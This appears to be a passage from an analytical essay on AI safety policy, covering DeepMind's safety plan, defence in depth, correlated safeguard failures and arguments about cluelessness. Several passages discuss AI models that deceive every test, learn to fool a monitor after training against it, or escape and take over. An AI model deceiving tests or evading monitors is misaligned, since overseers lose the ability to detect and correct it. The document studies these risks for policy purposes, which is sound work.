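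This evidence comes from the current way of building AI. If a different approach replaced it, as Byrnes expects, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their plan. They also warn that, even under the current approach, outsiders could discover a much better way to use a model that a company has already released, suddenly giving users abilities that the company's safety tests had not covered.

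DeepMind's assumption doesn't limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI systems do the research, research effort could grow explosively, and several years' worth of gradual steps might take a few weeks. Shah and colleagues therefore also need safety research to speed up. Suppose that, at today's pace, a danger arrives 12 months after the first warning and researchers need eight months to prepare. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the danger arrives after 36 days and the defence is ready after 24. If safety research becomes only four times as fast, the defence takes 61 days and comes too late. A legislature wouldn't speed up at all, so this assumption supports technical measures better than it supports new laws.

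The plan also relies partly on users to discover abilities that the developer missed. If each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing a hidden ability, at least one of a million users will almost certainly notice it, but with only 1,000 vetted users the chance is about 1%. A company that restricts its strongest model for security reasons loses most of this help.

Shah and colleagues leave some threats out of their plan. They assume that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models built by a few central developers, and they leave gradual disempowerment for others to address.

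### People who can act and want to

Disclosure laws, capability evaluations, interpretability and international incident channels produce information. They prevent harm only if someone has the power to respond to it and is willing to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have that power, and the committee in *AI 2027* is unwilling to respond.

Better information helps only if officials act on it. If they would ignore even a clear warning 40% of the time, perfect information could prevent at most 60% of disasters. Governments can look for this weakness in advance by asking who would receive a warning, what that person could order, and what they would lose by ordering it. In a race between rivals, they may lose their whole lead. Under gradual loss of control, millions of employers and officials could each respond to the same statistics, but none of them has authority over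 the overall trend.

Giving officials more power creates a different risk, because they may abuse it. In the simplest case, a power does 10 units of good if a government uses it well and 40 units of harm if the government abuses it, so it is worth granting only if the chance of abuse is below 20%. A government that passes this test today will also leave the power to its successors. If each of five successive governments has a 10% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one will is 41%.

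Even a well-meaning government may face the same pressures as a company. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, suggest that well-funded public projects could develop safer kinds of AI that companies avoid because those systems perform worse, since such projects don't face the same fear of falling behind. That is plausible for a small country with no hope of leading in AI, but much less so for the United States, whose leaders see themselves in a race with China.

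### Small benefits and scarce staff

A measure that does a little good under every threat model passes the no-regret test, but the people who would carry it out could usually do something else. Suppose an agency's specialists can either review companies' reports or prepare to shut down escaped models. Reviewing reports lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points whatever happens. Preparing for shutdowns lowers it by one percentage point in a fast takeover and has no effect otherwise. If the chance of a fast takeover is above 10%, preparing for shutdowns does more good, even though reviewing reports looks more robust.

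Political attention is harder to measure. A modest law may create an agency that makes the next law easier to pass, or it may let legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. Anyone who supports a weak measure as a first step should be able to say what the second step is and who would take it.

### Safeguards that fail together

Because no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that one can work when others fail. If a company has five safeguards that each fail 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five fail together only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵).

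Now add a 10% chance of something that defeats all five at once, such as a model that has learned to deceive every test. In general, if c is the chance of a common cause and q is each safeguard's chance of failing without one, the chance that all n safeguards fail is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

If there is a 10% chance of a common cause that defeats all five safeguards, and otherwise a 0.24% chance that they all fail, the total chance that all five fail is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024 ≈ 10.2%. This is about 42 times as high as without the common cause. Doubling the number of safeguards to ten reduces it only to 10.0%, while halving the chance of the common cause reduces it to 5.2%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of barriers and recommends barriers that measure different things and use different technologies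 or power sources.

Engineers describe this problem with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts it at about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when components share their design, environment or maintenance. In the example above it is about 27%, which is pessimistic by that standard. But even with a beta factor of 10%, five safeguards that each still fail 30% of the time would all fail together 3.2% of the time, 13 times as often as if they were independent.

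AI safeguards could easily share weaknesses, especially when AI models check one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Letting five of the programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other work suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models judging other models favour those similar to themselves. Using a different company's model as a monitor should therefore help, but it won't make the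 failures independent.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions that could defeat them. The cheapest techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, fail under nearly all the same conditions. Extreme or sudden increases in capability would threaten at least four of the seven techniques, so several safeguards may fail at once if the assumption of continuous progress is false. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training but applied the wrong lesson in new situations.

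Dung and Mai see promise in combining two techniques with mostly different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together these would cover most of the seven conditions, but both could fail if the model learned the wrong lesson from its training. As far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had built debate into a leading model. They call their analysis exploratory, and it has flaws. For instance, their text and table disagree about whether one technique is vulnerable to deception. The analysis is useful as a list of possible common causes, but it doesn't measure how often safeguards fail together.

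Competition may be the most important cause outside the technology itself of several safety measures failing together. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to shorten its tests, skip its audits and resist a pause, all at the same time. But a power company that can run its grid by hand can do so whatever the AI company does.

### Measures that work against each other

The benefits of separate safety measures don't always add up. For example, Shah and colleagues warn against training a model to stop setting off a monitor, because this can make the monitor less useful.

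Suppose ten of 100 models are misaligned and a monitor catches eight of them. Instead of withdrawing those eight, the company trains them until the monitor stops flagging them. Four become aligned and four learn to fool the monitor. The number of misaligned models has fallen from ten to six, but the number the monitor misses has risen from two to six.

To find such conflicts, people have to test measures together. The eight kinds of measure, which range from transparency to being ready to pause, form 28 pairs, and a government that checks each kind separately examines none of them. A scenario that includes all eight would expose at least some of the conflicts.

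### Futures that nobody has listed

All these tests depend on scenarios that somebody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates an argument from a 2025 series on "unawareness", the problem that people can imagine some important outcomes only vaguely and others not at all. The argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, however distant in space or time, people need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better.
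- If they understand those consequences too vaguely, they have no reason to expect one action to be better than the other, or to expect the two to be equally good.
- People's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that vague.

If all three are true, concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. For example, research on monitoring AI might prevent a takeover, or reassure a company enough to build a model it would otherwise have abandoned. Suppose reasonable estimates of the research's total value run from −5 to 8. With ordinary uncertainty, people could give each value a probability and take the average, but DiGiovanni thinks any precise set of probabilities would be arbitrary here. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 moves the range to −4 to 9, which still doesn't show whether the research does more good than harm. On this view, nobody could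 call such research a no-regret measure.

DiGiovanni argues that people have no reason to expect the unknown effects to cancel out exactly. Discovering a new danger should change what they expect from the dangers they haven't discovered, but nobody knows by how much.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have more faith in long-range judgements. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they consider five versions of the objection that people are clueless about such effects, including one about unawareness, and conclude that none defeats their case. DiGiovanni says they treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, as a lack of information about consequences that still lets people weigh one possibility against another. DiGiovanni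 answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that some effects last. Extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it would not fade. They estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would cut the chance of extinction within a century by about 1 in 2.2 million. Because they expect at least 10²⁴ future lives, that comes to roughly 200 million extra lives for every $100. This shows how much may be at stake, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because an unforeseen effect of the spending that raised the risk by the same amount would cause an equally large loss.

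Other defenders of acting under uncertainty recommend flexibility. When nobody knows which project is best, people can do more research or save their resources for later, as Greaves and MacAskill suggest. They can also favour reversible actions. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to these options too, since later generations might use the resources badly or the best opportunity might pass while people wait. But DiGiovanni adds that anyone who thinks cautious options avoid this problem should choose them over more popular projects whose benefits depend on arbitrary guesses.

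The objection is less damaging to governments than to longtermists. Officials mainly answer to people alive now, and can reasonably try to keep those people safe for the next few decades without calculating the effects on the next billion years. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how an action works and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Installing a software fix or cleaning hospital air meets that standard, shaping the values of a superintelligent system does not, and a treaty that changes how two great powers compete is somewhere in between.

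Reversibility is valuable for the same practical reason, because it limits harm that nobody foresaw. A rule that unexpectedly does 5 units of harm a year does 10 in total if it expires after two years and 100 if it lasts twenty. An expiry date helps even if officials never notice the harm, as long as they don't renew the rule automatically. Other decisions, such as replacing trained staff with AI, are reversible only in theory.
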